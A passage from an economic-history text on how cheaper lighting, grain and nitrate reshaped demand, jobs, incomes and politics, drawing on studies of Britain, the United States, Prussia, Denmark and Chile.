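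Incomes rose too, so Fouquet and Pearson tried to separate the effects of income and price. They fitted a statistical model to every fifty-year stretch from 1715–65 to 1958–2008, then, for each year, averaged the results from all the stretches that included it. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, reached 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below 1 around 1900 and has since stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. The income elasticity (the percentage by which use rises when income rises by one per cent) climbed from under 1 in the early nineteenth century to 3.3 in the 1880s, then fell to 0.3 by 2000. So the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use of a resource, held for Britain's lighting energy only until about 1900.

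Some of these estimates are shaky. Between 1750 and 1800 the price of light fell by 45 per cent and incomes fell by an eighth. The estimated elasticities imply that use per person should have nearly doubled, but it fell by about 15 per cent. For the years around 1850 to 1870, the model produced large negative income elasticities, which Fouquet and Pearson could not explain and left out. They also lacked adequate data on lamp prices, and they concede that the elasticities may be artefacts of their method.

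The broad pattern doesn't depend on the model, however. Light use grew 220-fold in the nineteenth century and 50-fold in the twentieth. If it had risen in exact proportion to incomes and in inverse proportion to the price of light, it would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth.

Fouquet and Pearson suggest that demand became more responsive because a little light only made household chores possible, whereas good light made it worth working, studying and going out after dark. Demand also depended on access, since many households could not afford the pipes for gas and got it only in the 1890s, when companies introduced coin-in-the-slot meters. Kerosene needed only a cheap lamp, so poorer families could use far more light from the 1860s. By the mid-twentieth century, most rooms were bright enough.

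### Saturation in cotton, steel and cars

Demand that responds strongly to price cuts at first and weakly later affects jobs. Bessen explains the change with Dupuit's idea that a lower price makes more uses worthwhile. If a product has 100 uses, with values spread evenly from nothing to £10, only 20 are worth paying for at a price of £8. A price cut of 1 per cent, or 8p, adds 0.8 of a use on average, which is 4 per cent of 20, so the elasticity of demand is 4. At a price of £2, 80 uses are already worth paying for, and a 1 per cent cut adds only 0.2 of a use, so the elasticity is 0.25. The elasticity is 1 at £5, where total spending peaks.

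Bessen fitted a version of this model to American cotton, steel and motor manufacturing. The elasticity of demand for steel fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and that for motor vehicles from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Output per worker kept rising in all three industries, but employment grew for decades and then fell. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile job losses since 1950 to productivity growing faster than demand, but only about a third of those since 1995, when foreign competition destroyed much of the American clothing industry that had bought the cloth.

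Three industries are a small sample, and light does not quite fit the model, in which elasticity can only fall as a product gets cheaper. If Fouquet and Pearson are right, the elasticity for light rose for decades before it fell, perhaps because people found new uses for good light. Early elasticity figures for a new product may therefore understate how much people will eventually buy.

Bessen also tested the idea on computers, reasoning that demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation than demand for most services. From 1984 to 2007, computer use was associated with job growth about 1 per cent a year faster outside manufacturing, and with job losses of about 3 per cent a year within it. When he controlled for fixed differences between industries, the effect was negative in both groups, but more so in manufacturing. This is decent evidence that saturation makes job losses worse,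 but weak evidence that computers created jobs in the industries that used them.

### Whale oil and kerosene

A popular story holds that kerosene ended American whaling. The country's whaling fleet had 672 vessels and 16,600 seamen in the mid-1840s, but only about forty vessels by 1901–05. *In Retrospect*, the last chapter of Davis, Gallman and Gleiter's (1997) history of the industry, gives figures that can be used to test the story. When demand for a product falls, its price and output both fall, but when the product becomes harder to produce, output falls and the price rises.

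Whale oil output fell first while prices were rising, then while they were falling. Output of sperm oil, the best kind, fell by 44 per cent between 1836–40 and 1856–60, while its price rose by about half. Output of ordinary whale oil fell by almost two-thirds in the fifteen years after 1846–50, and its price, adjusted for inflation, rose by nearly 170 per cent. The first successful American oil well was drilled in 1859, so for most of this time whalers' difficulty was cost, not competition from petroleum. After the Civil War, prices fell along with output. Between 1861–65 and 1901–05, output of ordinary whale oil fell by 97 per cent and its price by 31 per cent.

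Labour was a large part of the cost problem. Factories on shore bid up wages and took many of the best crewmen. By the 1880s an American labourer earned about $1.30 a day, compared with $0.30 in Norway, where whaling was expanding. Confederate raiders also hurt the industry by attacking whaling ships during the Civil War.

Depleted stocks explain much less. In *Natural Resources* (1997), another chapter of the book, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter estimate that whalers of all nations killed between 184,000 and 331,000 sperm whales from 1805 to 1900, out of an original 1.8 to 2.4 million. Estimates of the original stock rest on models of food supply and breeding, so they could be badly wrong. But even if the original stock was only 900,000, their central estimate of 236,000 kills would be about a quarter of it, spread over 96 years. The average sperm whale caught also yielded as much oil at the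 end of the century as at the beginning, whereas heavy hunting should have left younger, smaller whales.

Other species suffered more. Whalers killed over 60 per cent of the original bowhead population of the western Arctic and slaughtered gray whales in their calving grounds off Mexico. But grays never supplied more than a small part of the oil, and bowheads were probably still fairly numerous when the fleet began its steep decline. Surviving whales may also have learned to avoid boats, which would have raised the cost of whaling even without a shortage of whales.

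Lighting had become a minor use of sperm oil in America before kerosene arrived. *Product Markets* (1997), from the same book, shows that the main use by then was lubricating machinery. By the late 1850s New England's cotton mills alone could have used more sperm oil on their spindles than reached the whole American market. *Financial History* (2021) lists lard oil and camphene, a blend of tree extracts and alcohol, among the other lamp fuels on sale in 1850. Kerosene then took most of what remained of the lighting market, and by-products of petroleum refining replaced whale oil as a lubricant. The decline therefore began before petroleum, which then removed the high prices that might have brought whaling back.

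The owners came out of whaling's decline rather well. Davis and colleagues describe New Bedford's great whaling families putting their money into railways, banks and cotton mills, and Weston Howland opened the town's first petroleum refinery. But they could not move their wooden ships, harpoons, or captains' knowledge of where sperm whales fed, which were of little use in the new Norwegian industry that hunted faster species from steamships. Crews took a share of the catch instead of a wage, so they bore part of every fall in price. Rising pay on shore gave many of them the option of other work, which the handloom weavers of Lancashire had lacked.

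Cheap light did not save the whales. Whalers killed more than a million blue and fin whales in the Antarctic between 1904 and 1978.

### Candle makers and gas companies

Candle makers who used spermaceti, the wax from sperm whales, lost their market faster than the sellers of sperm oil did. Refiners responded by pressing the raw material harder to get more oil and less wax. Davis and colleagues reproduce an 1889 description of one New Bedford factory, George Delano's Sons, which by then also made candles from paraffin wax and refined fish and cottonseed oil. The factory could change materials because its skills and presses also worked on other fats. Few livelihoods depended on refining, which employed 337 people in the United States in 1860, compared with 12,301 in whaling.

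British gas companies had decades to adapt to electric light. According to Fouquet and Pearson, about 200 were in business by 1829, and gas had largely replaced tallow candles by 1850. Electric bulbs appeared around 1880, but gas engineers responded with the incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame. Electric light became cheaper than gas light only in the 1920s. By then the companies had other customers, because the same pipes could supply cookers and heaters. Lighting took about 91 per cent of Britain's gas in 1900, 50 per cent in 1930 and 5 per cent in 1950. The percentages are partly guesswork, but the companies clearly survived the loss of lighting, their original market.

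### The share that innovators kept

Edison and a few others made fortunes from light. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates the share of cost savings that innovators in general keep. The larger that share, the more profits rise with productivity and the less prices fall. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity, prices and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001.

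He concluded that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and that imitation erodes this share by roughly 20 per cent a year. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2 per cent of its total value. For example, if an invention saves £100 a year for ever, the saving is worth about £1,100 today at an interest rate of 9 per cent. The innovator's profit, which starts at £7 a year and shrinks by a fifth annually, is worth about £24, or roughly 2.2 per cent of that total.

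The result depends on the interest rate (at 5 per cent the share would be 1.4 per cent) and on how fast profits erode, which is hard to measure. It is also an average across the whole economy, and much productivity growth comes from public research or better management that no firm could have charged for. Gains that companies paid inventors as salaries do not count as profit. A firm with a lasting monopoly can keep far more than 2 per cent, and the data end before today's largest technology companies grew to their present size.

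## Cheap American grain in Europe, 1870 to 1913

Unlike yarn and light, wheat became cheap in Europe mainly because it got cheaper to move. American farmers had plenty of cheap land, but in the early nineteenth century the cost of transport kept most of their wheat out of Europe. Railways and steamships later lowered that cost.

### How the price gap closed

Between 1800 and 1840 wheat cost about twice as much in Britain as in the United States, according to O'Rourke and Williamson (2002) in *From Malthus to Ohlin*. The gap then shrank fast and had almost gone by 1914. In 1913 the average price in English and Welsh markets was the same as the price in Chicago. (The two prices can't be for quite the same wheat, since nobody carried grain across an ocean for nothing.)

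After the American Civil War ended in 1865, railways spread through the grain country of the Midwest and connected it to the ports. Steamships were also getting faster, bigger and more reliable. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) reports that Atlantic freight rates fell by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1840, for a total fall of roughly 70 per cent by 1914.

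Merchants ship wheat whenever the price difference between two markets is bigger than the cost of transport. Their trade raises the price where they buy and lowers it where they sell, so European prices fell by less than the gap between American and European prices did. Suppose wheat costs 20 shillings in Chicago and 40 in Liverpool, and cheaper transport cuts the difference to 3 shillings. The price might rise to 30 in Chicago and fall to 33 in Liverpool, a drop of less than a fifth.

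In Britain, the Corn Laws had also kept grain out. From 1815 they barred foreign wheat unless the home price reached 82.5 shillings a quarter (eight bushels, or about a quarter of a ton). Later governments loosened the rules, and Robert Peel's government repealed them in 1846. Wheat imports grew from 1.4 million quarters in 1846 to 9 million in 1871 and about 16 million in 1901, while the New World's share of them rose from 17 to 95 per cent. Heblich and colleagues measure the English wheat price relative to the prices of pastoral products such as beef, butter and wool. With the years before 1792 set at 100, this relative price averaged 91 in 1815–46, 78 in 1846–71 and 58 in 1871–1901.

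This fall is small compared with the 79 per cent for coarse yarn, and it took decades. Its effects were also easy to mistake for bad luck. English harvests were poor in the late 1870s and disastrous in 1879. Bad harvests had once raised prices, which made up part of farmers' losses, but now American wheat held prices down. A royal commission that reported in 1882 still blamed farmers' troubles mainly on the weather.

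### Why rents fell everywhere and wages did not

O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, estimated what cheap grain did to incomes. It lowered land rents throughout Europe. It raised real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, in Britain and lowered them elsewhere. The difference follows from a specific-factors model, in which some resources can serve only one industry and others can move:

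1. Farms use land and labour to grow food, and factories use capital and labour to make goods. Land is no use to a factory, but workers can go to either.
2. The price of grain falls and the price of factory goods stays the same. What a farm worker produces is now worth less, so farmers employ fewer people at the old wage.
3. The workers they let go look for jobs in factories, which pushes wages down there too. Wages fall by less than the price of grain, because factories take people on as labour gets cheaper.
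4. The landowner's wage bill per worker has fallen by a smaller percentage than the price of his grain, so his rent falls by a larger one.
5. The worker earns less money but pays less for bread. He is better off only if his cost of living has fallen by more than his wage.

Step 5 depends on the share of workers' spending that goes on grain, s, and the share of the workforce in farming, a. If the price of grain falls by x per cent, the cost of living falls by about s times x per cent. If farms and factories respond equally strongly to a change in wages, the wage falls by about a times x per cent. The real wage therefore changes by roughly (s − a) times x per cent, and workers gain if grain's share of their spending is larger than farming's share of the workforce.

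If grain takes a quarter of workers' spending and its price falls by 30 per cent, real wages rise by about 2.5 per cent in a country with a sixth of its workforce in farming, which was roughly the British position. In Germany, where 43 per cent of the workforce was in agriculture in 1882, the same calculation gives a fall of more than 5 per cent. That overstates the German loss, because much of German farming didn't produce grain and prices fell less on the Continent than in Britain. The fall is also relative to what real wages would otherwise have been, in decades when industry was raising wages.

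The landowners who lost from cheap grain were richer than the hand spinners and weavers of the cotton trade. In 1876 estates of more than 1,000 acres held about 80 per cent of the land in Great Britain. O'Rourke and Williamson show that English farm wages fell relative to land rents from 1500 until around 1850, when the trend reversed. They argue that trade contributed as much as industrialisation to the reversal. Trade can't be the whole explanation for Europe, because the same reversal came around 1800 in France, long before American grain arrived in quantity.

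### Wheat parishes and grass parishes

O'Rourke's model has one rent and one wage for each country, but the loss within a country depended heavily on what the land was good for. Western England and Wales are wet and hilly and suit grass, while the east is drier and flatter and suits wheat. Heblich and colleagues used climate and soil data to rate more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales for growing wheat. They compared the better-suited half with the other half across the nineteenth century, allowing for distance from coal, market towns, London and Manchester.

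The populations of the two halves followed similar trends until 1841. They diverged after the Corn Laws were repealed, clearly so from 1871. By 1901 the population of the wheat parishes had fallen about 18 per cent behind that of the others, and by the end of the century the rental value of their land and buildings was about 24 per cent behind. The number of people on poor relief rose in wheat districts relative to the rest. That difference narrowed somewhat in the last two decades of the century, probably because many people in difficulty had left.

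These figures are differences between wheat and grass parishes, so a wheat parish could have grown and still fallen 18 per cent behind. They also overstate the damage to the wheat parishes, because a labourer who moved from a wheat parish to a grass parish reduced the population of one and added to that of the other.

The area under cereals shrank by 29 per cent between 1871 and 1901, and permanent pasture grew by 35 per cent. Grazing needs far fewer people than ploughing, sowing, weeding and threshing. Between 1851 and 1901 farm labourers' share of employment dropped by more than 20 percentage points in the eastern parishes best suited to wheat, and by less than 10 in the western parishes least suited to it. Farm machinery was also spreading, but if it had been the main cause of this decline, arable farming would have become more profitable and farmers would have ploughed more land rather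 than less.

Heblich and colleagues also followed individual men from one census to the next, matching them by name, age and county of birth. On average, about 30 per cent moved to another district between censuses. Between the 1850s and the 1890s this share rose by 5 percentage points more in wheat parishes than elsewhere, and much of the extra movement was from the countryside to towns. Men from wheat parishes became more likely to change both occupation and district, but no more likely to change occupation without moving. More than two-thirds of moves between parishes were under 50 kilometres. The method could match only about 30 per cent of the population and leaves out women, because many changed their surname on marriage.

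Heblich and colleagues estimated the overall gain with a model in which workers can move between parishes and landowners can't. They fed in the actual fall in crop prices, 19 per cent relative to pastoral products, and held everything else constant. Rents in the model fell by up to 10 per cent in the best wheat parishes and rose by up to 10 per cent in the worst, where new arrivals increased the demand for land. These rents cover houses and shops as well as fields, so they can rise in places even if farm rents fall. Workers as a whole gained 3.65 per cent in the 2024 version of the paper and about 4 per cent in a set of the team's slides. The 2025 version again finds modest overall gains and much larger redistribution.

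A gain of 4 per cent over half a century is small, and it is an average for workers after they have settled wherever suits them best. The calculation leaves out the years on poor relief and the cost of moving. The measured gap in property values between east and west is also wider than the gap between the model's best and worst parishes, so the wheat-growing east probably had other problems besides cheap grain.

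### Migration in Prussia

Prussia, the largest German state, had big grain estates in the east and fast-growing industry in Berlin, Saxony and the Rhineland. In *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, Bräuer and Kersting studied Prussian counties that grew the crops the Americas were exporting. Employment and total income fell in these counties, but income per head did not, and politics did not polarise. They attribute the stable income per head and the lack of polarisation to migration.

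Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting explain the method in an earlier draft, *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization* (2021). For each crop, they divided the rise in German imports from the United States and Argentina among counties according to how much of the crop each one grew. Imports might have risen because German farms were failing for some other reason, so they used Italy's imports from the same two countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from American supply.

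An extra 15 marks of imports per worker (the average wage was 635 marks a year) lowered a county's employment growth by about half a percentage point a year, when average growth was 2 per cent. The same increase in imports raised net departures by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the population a year. Fewer than half of all Prussians had jobs and migrants were mostly of working age, so these departures could explain a good part of the shortfall in employment, though perhaps not all of it.

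The finding that income per head did not fall is weaker than it looks. Prussia published income tax figures for only 37 districts, so Bräuer and colleagues divided each district's income among its counties by population, treating town and country separately. Two rural counties in the same district therefore have the same estimated income per head, even if American wheat had ruined one of them. The wages of rural day labourers are a better test and also show no fall, but the data cover only 1892 to 1901. Neither measure includes what happened to the people who left.

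The finding also doesn't contradict O'Rourke's result that cheap grain lowered wages on the Continent. If displaced farm workers pushed wages down everywhere in Prussia, a comparison between counties would not show the fall.

Migration itself is well documented. More than 30 per cent of workers in Brandenburg (including Berlin) had come from other provinces. They were less skilled on average than the locals, and their share was highest in chemicals and machinery, which were becoming more competitive abroad. According to Bräuer and Kersting's summary, *Labour Mobility Mitigating Trade Shocks*, people went to cities where migrants from their county had gone before. Factory work required strength but little training, so farm labourers lost few marketable skills by moving. Unlike most English hand spinners and weavers, Prussian labourers who lost their jobs could travel by rail to places where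 industry was booming.

By 1910, fifteen years of rising imports had lowered employment in the hardest-hit quarter of Prussian counties by about 18 per cent. Bräuer and colleagues compare this with American counties exposed to recent import competition, where employment was about 8 per cent lower after 25 years. People left the Prussian counties faster, which was good for the labourers who moved but presumably less good for village shopkeepers.

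### The coalitions behind tariffs and free trade

Britain kept its ports open and removed the last small duty on wheat in 1869. Germany introduced a duty of 10 marks a ton in 1879 and raised it to 50 marks by 1887. France raised its duty from almost nothing to 3 francs per 100 kilograms in 1885 and to 7 francs in 1894.

The political scientist Peter Gourevitch compared these responses in 1977 and explained them by the alliances that each country's producers could form. In Germany, the owners of the eastern estates wanted protection from American wheat and Russian rye, and the iron and steel firms wanted protection from British competitors. Each supported the other's tariff, in what historians call the alliance of iron and rye. Consumers, exporters of finished goods and small farmers who bought animal feed lost out, and they never combined as effectively. French industrialists and farmers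 made a similar bargain, helped by the large number of farmers who could vote. In Britain, manufacturers sold worldwide and wanted cheap food for their workers, while bankers and shipowners earned their income from trade. British landowners had nobody to ally with, and many also had income from mines, docks or city property.

O'Rourke's results point to a reason other than skill at making alliances. Cheap grain raised British workers' real wages, so free trade benefited a large group. On the Continent, more people earned their living from farming, and workers gained less or lost. He concludes that these differences partly explain why the policies differed.

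Bräuer and colleagues dispute the idea that imports created the demand for protection in Germany. They found that constituencies more exposed to American crops did not move towards the Conservatives, the main party of protection, or towards the radical right. They found the same in an additional test for the 1870s, when Germany turned to tariffs.

This is good evidence that the losers' votes didn't drive the policy. It bears less on Gourevitch's argument, which is mainly about organised interests bargaining at national level. A few hundred estate owners with access to the chancellor could get a tariff without a single constituency changing hands. Eastern grain districts had also been voting Conservative for years, so the party had little room to gain there. And Germany had tariffs throughout the study period. Protected farmers had less reason to turn to extremists, so the calm in Prussia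 can't be credited to migration alone.

### What tariffs achieved and who paid

O'Rourke found that tariffs raised rents by amounts that differed between countries. Tariffs didn't keep people on the land, however. The departures from Prussia's grain counties all happened while tariffs were in place, and agriculture's share of the German workforce fell by 8 percentage points between 1882 and 1907.

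People who bought bread paid for the grain tariffs. In the mid-1890s the German duty on wheat and rye was 35 marks a ton for most foreign suppliers. If the home price rose by the full amount, a family of five that ate a ton of grain a year paid an extra 35 marks, or nearly three weeks of the average wage. The treasury received this money on imported grain, but on home-grown grain it went to the seller, in proportion to how much he sold. On the same assumption, an estate selling 500 tons a year gained 17,500 marks and a smallholder selling two tons gained 70, while a farmer who bought grain to fatten pigs lost money. Governments partly offset the livestock farmers' losses by also restricting imports of meat and live animals, often on grounds of disease, which made meat more expensive for the family too.

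If O'Rourke is right that cheap grain lowered wages on the Continent, the tariff must have offset part of that fall by keeping up demand for farm labour. This gain depended on how many people worked in farming, so it shrank as industry grew. German Social Democrats didn't believe in it and campaigned against the grain duties as a tax on the poor. Industrial workers could see what bread cost, but they had no way to see what their wages would have been without the tariff.

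British landowners and farmers got very little help. Tenant farmers went bankrupt, especially in the wheat districts, and great estates sold land as rents fell. In 1896 Parliament halved the local taxes on farmland, which helped landowners and tenants but not labourers who had lost their jobs.

### Denmark's change of product

Danish farmers had exported grain to Britain and were as exposed to American competition as anyone. Denmark let the cheap grain in, and its farmers fed it to cows and pigs. The fall in prices hurt farmers who sold grain but lowered costs for those who sold butter and bacon. By the 1880s Denmark imported more grain than it exported.

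Danish farmers needed new equipment and new organisation to move from grain to butter and bacon. The mechanical cream separator, which came into use around 1880, let dairies make butter of even quality from the milk of many small herds. Farmers in west Jutland set up a co-operative dairy in 1882 to share the cost of the machinery, and by 1914 Denmark had more than a thousand co-operative dairies. When Germany closed its border to live Danish pigs in 1887, farmers founded co-operative slaughterhouses and sold bacon to Britain instead.

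Producers of animal products also faced American competition. According to O'Rourke and Williamson, bacon cost 92.5 per cent more in London than in Cincinnati in 1870, but only 17.9 per cent more in 1913. The Danes, a short voyage from the London market, had to compete on quality and regular supply.

Farmers elsewhere made some of the same changes under other policies. English farmers turned wheat fields into pasture, and Bräuer and Kersting report a shift towards livestock in the Prussian counties that imports hit hardest, although in their 2021 draft they had found no move out of the affected crops. Denmark went furthest, and it had some advantages that were hard to copy. Most of its land belonged to family farmers who worked it themselves, so the people who had to change what they produced also kept the profit. Denmark was also small, with about two million people, and sold to a much larger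 country. If Germany and France had turned their wheat land over to dairy cows and sent the butter to London, the price of butter would have fallen too.

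## Chilean nitrate and the arrival of synthetic fertiliser

Danish farmers could sell butter and bacon instead when grain became cheap, but Chile had fewer alternatives when its main export, nitrate, lost its value. Farmers used the mineral as fertiliser, and factories turned it into explosives. A tax on nitrate exports paid for much of the Chilean state, so the collapse hurt the government as well as miners and mine owners.

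### A state that lived on nitrate

Crops need nitrogen, and each harvest removes some from the soil. Sodium nitrate, also called saltpetre, replaces it. Almost all of the world's natural supply of sodium nitrate lay in the Atacama Desert, where too little rain falls to wash the salt out of the ground. Chile took the nitrate fields from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83). By the 1890s, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used in the world, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

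British and other foreign firms owned most of the early works, and Chile took its share of the profits through a duty on exports. *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026) reports that nitrate at its peak provided over half of public revenue and more than three-quarters of exports. *La COSACH y la crisis de la industria salitrera* (González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán, 2021) puts the duty's share of revenue at 68 per cent in 1894 and 60 per cent in 1916.

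Foreign farmers probably paid much of this tax. *Market Power and Commodity Prices*, which covers the 1820s to 1930, tested whether large exporters could pass higher costs on to their customers and found that Chile's nitrate producers could. The duty was therefore a way to collect the rent on nitrate. It also spared wealthy Chileans from direct taxes. The government had begun to tax incomes and inheritances in 1879 but dropped its direct taxes by the mid-1890s. *The Politics of Direct Taxation in Chile, 1870s–1890s* attributes this to a dominant part of the economic elite, which no longer wanted to pay them.

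### Nitrogen from the air

Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in tight pairs that most plants can't use. Before the First World War the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF. The Haber–Bosch process works like this:

1. The plant mixes three parts of hydrogen, then usually made from coal and steam, with one part of nitrogen from the air.
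2. It compresses the mixture to around 200 times normal air pressure and passes it over a hot iron catalyst, where some of the gas turns into ammonia.
3. It cools the mixture until the ammonia becomes liquid, draws that off, and sends the remaining gas round again.

Ammonia reacts with sulphuric acid to make ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser. Wilhelm Ostwald developed a process that turns ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. So any industrial country with coal and enough capital could replace Chilean nitrate in both fertiliser and explosives.

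BASF opened its first full-scale plant in 1913, when Chile still supplied over half of the world's nitrogen. The First World War then sped up the shift to synthetic nitrogen. Germany had bought 38 per cent of Chile's nitrate exports in 1912, more than any other country, but a British blockade cut off its supply completely from 1915. The German army could not keep fighting without nitrogen for explosives, so the government had reason to expand synthetic production at almost any cost. No fertiliser company would have built so many plants so quickly in peacetime. After the war, the plants' owners could sell fertiliser at any price above running costs.

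Chile hardly felt the threat from synthetic fertiliser during the First World War. Explosives accounted for a fifth of its nitrate exports before 1914, and military uses accounted for almost four-fifths during the war, according to 1914-1918-online. Exports peaked at nearly 3 million tons in 1916, and the United States replaced Germany as the largest customer.

### Warnings in the 1910s and 1920s

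*El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016) argues that the nitrate era ended in 1919, not during the Great Depression as historians have usually held. Exports fell from 2.9 million tonnes in 1918 to 0.9 million in 1919, and were still only 1.1 million in 1921. The value of production fell from $408 million in 1913 to $158 million in 1922. Even before the war, in 1913, producers had to cut their output quotas because they couldn't sell everything they made.

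Alejandro Bertrand, a Chilean expert on the fertiliser market, had been warning of the danger since 1910, but most people thought he was exaggerating. An anonymous book of 1918 mocked his "sinister" judgements, and a government commission that toured the nitrate provinces in 1919 came back optimistic. These doubts were understandable. Exports could be expected to fall when wartime demand for explosives ended, the price reached a record $86.50 a tonne in 1920, and by 1924–25 exports had recovered to 2.4 million tonnes. Like the Lancashire weavers of 1819, Chilean officials faced a temporary slump and a permanent loss at the same time.

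By 1922, German producers were selling synthetic nitrate for less than the natural kind. Chile kept up its tonnage reasonably well during the 1920s, but other countries supplied nearly all the growth. In 1929–30 Chile produced 500,000 tonnes and the rest of the world produced 2.6 million, almost half of it in Germany. These must be tonnes of nitrogen, which makes up about a sixth of the weight of nitrate. If Chile's output was about the same as before the war while its share fell from a half to a sixth, the world was using roughly three times as much nitrogen. Most of the benefit went to farmers and the people they fed.

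### Why the tax stayed

A country that dominates a market can gain from taxing its exports, because it sells less but at a higher price. In the textbook case, the best tax is 1/e of the selling price, where e is the price elasticity of demand for that country's exports. This elasticity depends on the country's market share, s:

e = (E + (1 − s) × R) / s

E is the elasticity of world demand, and R is the percentage by which rivals increase output when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose that E is 1 and R is 2. Both numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If Chile has four-fifths of the market, its best tax is 57 per cent of the price. The best tax falls to 25 per cent if Chile has half the market, and to 8 per cent if it has a fifth. Chile should therefore have cut its duty repeatedly as synthetic production spread.

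Lüders and Wagner (2003), in *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance*, simulated the best export tax on Chilean nitrate over the half-century from 1880 and found that the actual tax could not adapt. Harris (2024), in *Does the case of the Chilean nitrate boom support activist or deterministic…*, reports from their figures that Chile's share of world production fell from over 90 per cent to 20 per cent during the period, and that the tax was too high from 1910.

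Lüders and Wagner attribute this to the treasury's incentives. Once a tax supplies a large part of a government's income, the treasury resists changing it. If nitrate duties bring in 60 per cent of revenue, halving them immediately costs the government up to 30 per cent of its income, while the benefit, a larger industry, comes ten or twenty years later. Chilean cabinets before 1925 often lasted only a few months, so few ministers could expect to see that benefit. Lüders and Wagner also accept that nobody could easily have predicted how much market power Chile would have left.

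That excuse weakened with time. Politicians debated the tax throughout the 1920s, and President Arturo Alessandri appointed a special commission to study it. The delay also reduced government revenue. The 1926 budget counted on 62 million pesos from an auction of nitrate land, but the sale raised less than 400,000 because producers stayed away, not knowing what the government would do about the duty.

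Harris doubts that a lower duty in 1910 would have saved the industry. The producers had invested little for twenty years and might have kept the savings. They had also formed cartels to keep prices high, which protected inefficient works and increased the incentive to develop a substitute. Output per worker fell by 20 per cent between 1894 and 1920.

Both arguments have some merit, but a well-designed tax cut could have protected only jobs and tonnage, not revenue, because the best tax on a product with a good substitute is small. To keep its income, the government needed other taxes while nitrate was still profitable, or savings invested outside nitrate.

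### The Guggenheims and COSACH

The older nitrate works used the Shanks process, which dissolved the nitrate out of the ore in hot water and had changed little since the 1880s. The Guggenheims, an American mining family who already dominated Chilean copper, developed a cheaper method that could also handle poor ore. They started production in 1926 and took over Lautaro, their main local competitor, in 1929.

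Carlos Ibáñez, an army officer who had ruled Chile as president since 1927, wanted to bring the whole industry together. Under pressure from him, Congress passed a law in July 1930 creating the Compañía de Salitre de Chile (COSACH). The state held half the shares, and two companies that the Guggenheims controlled held another 35 per cent. According to *Disruptive Technologies, Financial Crisis and Political Shocks*, the partners hoped that a near-monopoly over Chilean exports would strengthen their bargaining position in cartel talks with the European makers of synthetic nitrogen.

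The law finally abolished the export duty for COSACH. Time's *Business & Finance* reported that the duty had brought in $30 million the year before and that the government would take dividends instead. This made nitrate cheaper to sell, but it was a bad exchange for the treasury. Exporters had owed the duty on every ton, whether or not they made a profit, whereas a company pays dividends only after it has paid its creditors. COSACH also promised the treasury fixed payments for its first four years, but it began with debts of 1,564 million pesos, more than half of its nominal capital. González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán add that the state contributed its nitrate land, while the American companies contributed no plant, only debts they had taken over from other firms.

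COSACH concentrated production in the two big Guggenheim plants and left many Shanks works idle. In 1930–31 it couldn't sell everything it produced. It failed to raise new capital, and the government announced its liquidation in January 1933.

### Default and the fall of Ibáñez

Rodríguez-Morales reports that the price of nitrate fell by more than 90 per cent, presumably from its post-war peak, and that over 200 works closed. Copper, Chile's other important mineral, collapsed at the same time. According to Wikipedia's *Great Depression in Chile*, exports fell from $279 million in 1929 to $35 million in 1932, and the League of Nations judged Chile the country worst hit by the Depression. The article also puts the number of unemployed nitrate workers at 50,000 by 1932. Many had lived in company towns in the desert, so they lost their homes along with their jobs.

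Harris describes how Ibáñez's government borrowed heavily abroad between 1928 and 1931 to pay for huge public works, with the high price of nitrate as security. By 1930 Chile owed foreign banks more than twice as much as in 1920. Loans kept the economy going for a while after the crash of 1929, but then they stopped, and in 1931 Chile suspended payments on its foreign debt. The government covered its deficits by printing money, and inflation rose from 1932.

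Ibáñez resigned on 26 July 1931, after days of strikes and demonstrations by students, doctors and lawyers. His elected successor, Juan Esteban Montero, governed from December until June 1932, when a group of officers and civilians overthrew him and proclaimed a socialist republic. Its best-known leader, the air force commander Marmaduke Grove, lost power within two weeks to Carlos Dávila, a journalist and former ambassador, who governed until the army removed him in September. Two caretakers followed. Alessandri won the election that October, returned to the presidency in December and served a full six-year term.

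The decline of nitrate was only part of the reason for Ibáñez's fall. By 1929 the nitrate duty supplied only 24 per cent of public revenue, partly because Chile had brought back an income tax in 1924. In 1931 the end of foreign lending probably hurt the government more than the loss of the duty did. Ibáñez had also made many enemies by exiling opponents and restricting the press, and they were ready to act when he weakened. One country can't show how often governments fall when they lose commodity revenue.

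### Synthetic nitrate and the Depression

Synthetic nitrate and the Depression hit Chile so close together that their effects are hard to tell apart, and nobody seems to have measured them separately. Chile had already lost most of its market share before 1929, and nitrate's share of public revenue had fallen from 60 to 24 per cent, so the Depression can't have caused either decline. But 1929 was a good year for nitrate exports, so the Depression contributed a lot to the mass closures of the next three years.

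According to Harris, Lüders and Wagner also argue that the final collapse of nitrate alone would not have forced Chile off the gold standard. If they are right, Chile would have had a severe financial crisis in the early 1930s even without synthetic nitrate.

The industry's later recovery also helps to separate the effects of the slump from those of synthetic competition. *Fertilizer for Victory* describes an industry that came out of bankruptcy and had recovered by the Second World War. *The Demographic Consequences of the End of Chile's Nitrate Boom, c.1907–1940* finds no substantial fall in production, which can hardly be true of the worst years but may be true of the period as a whole. Much of the lost tonnage therefore came back when demand recovered, as it would after any slump, but the rent did not, because synthetic plants now limited the price.

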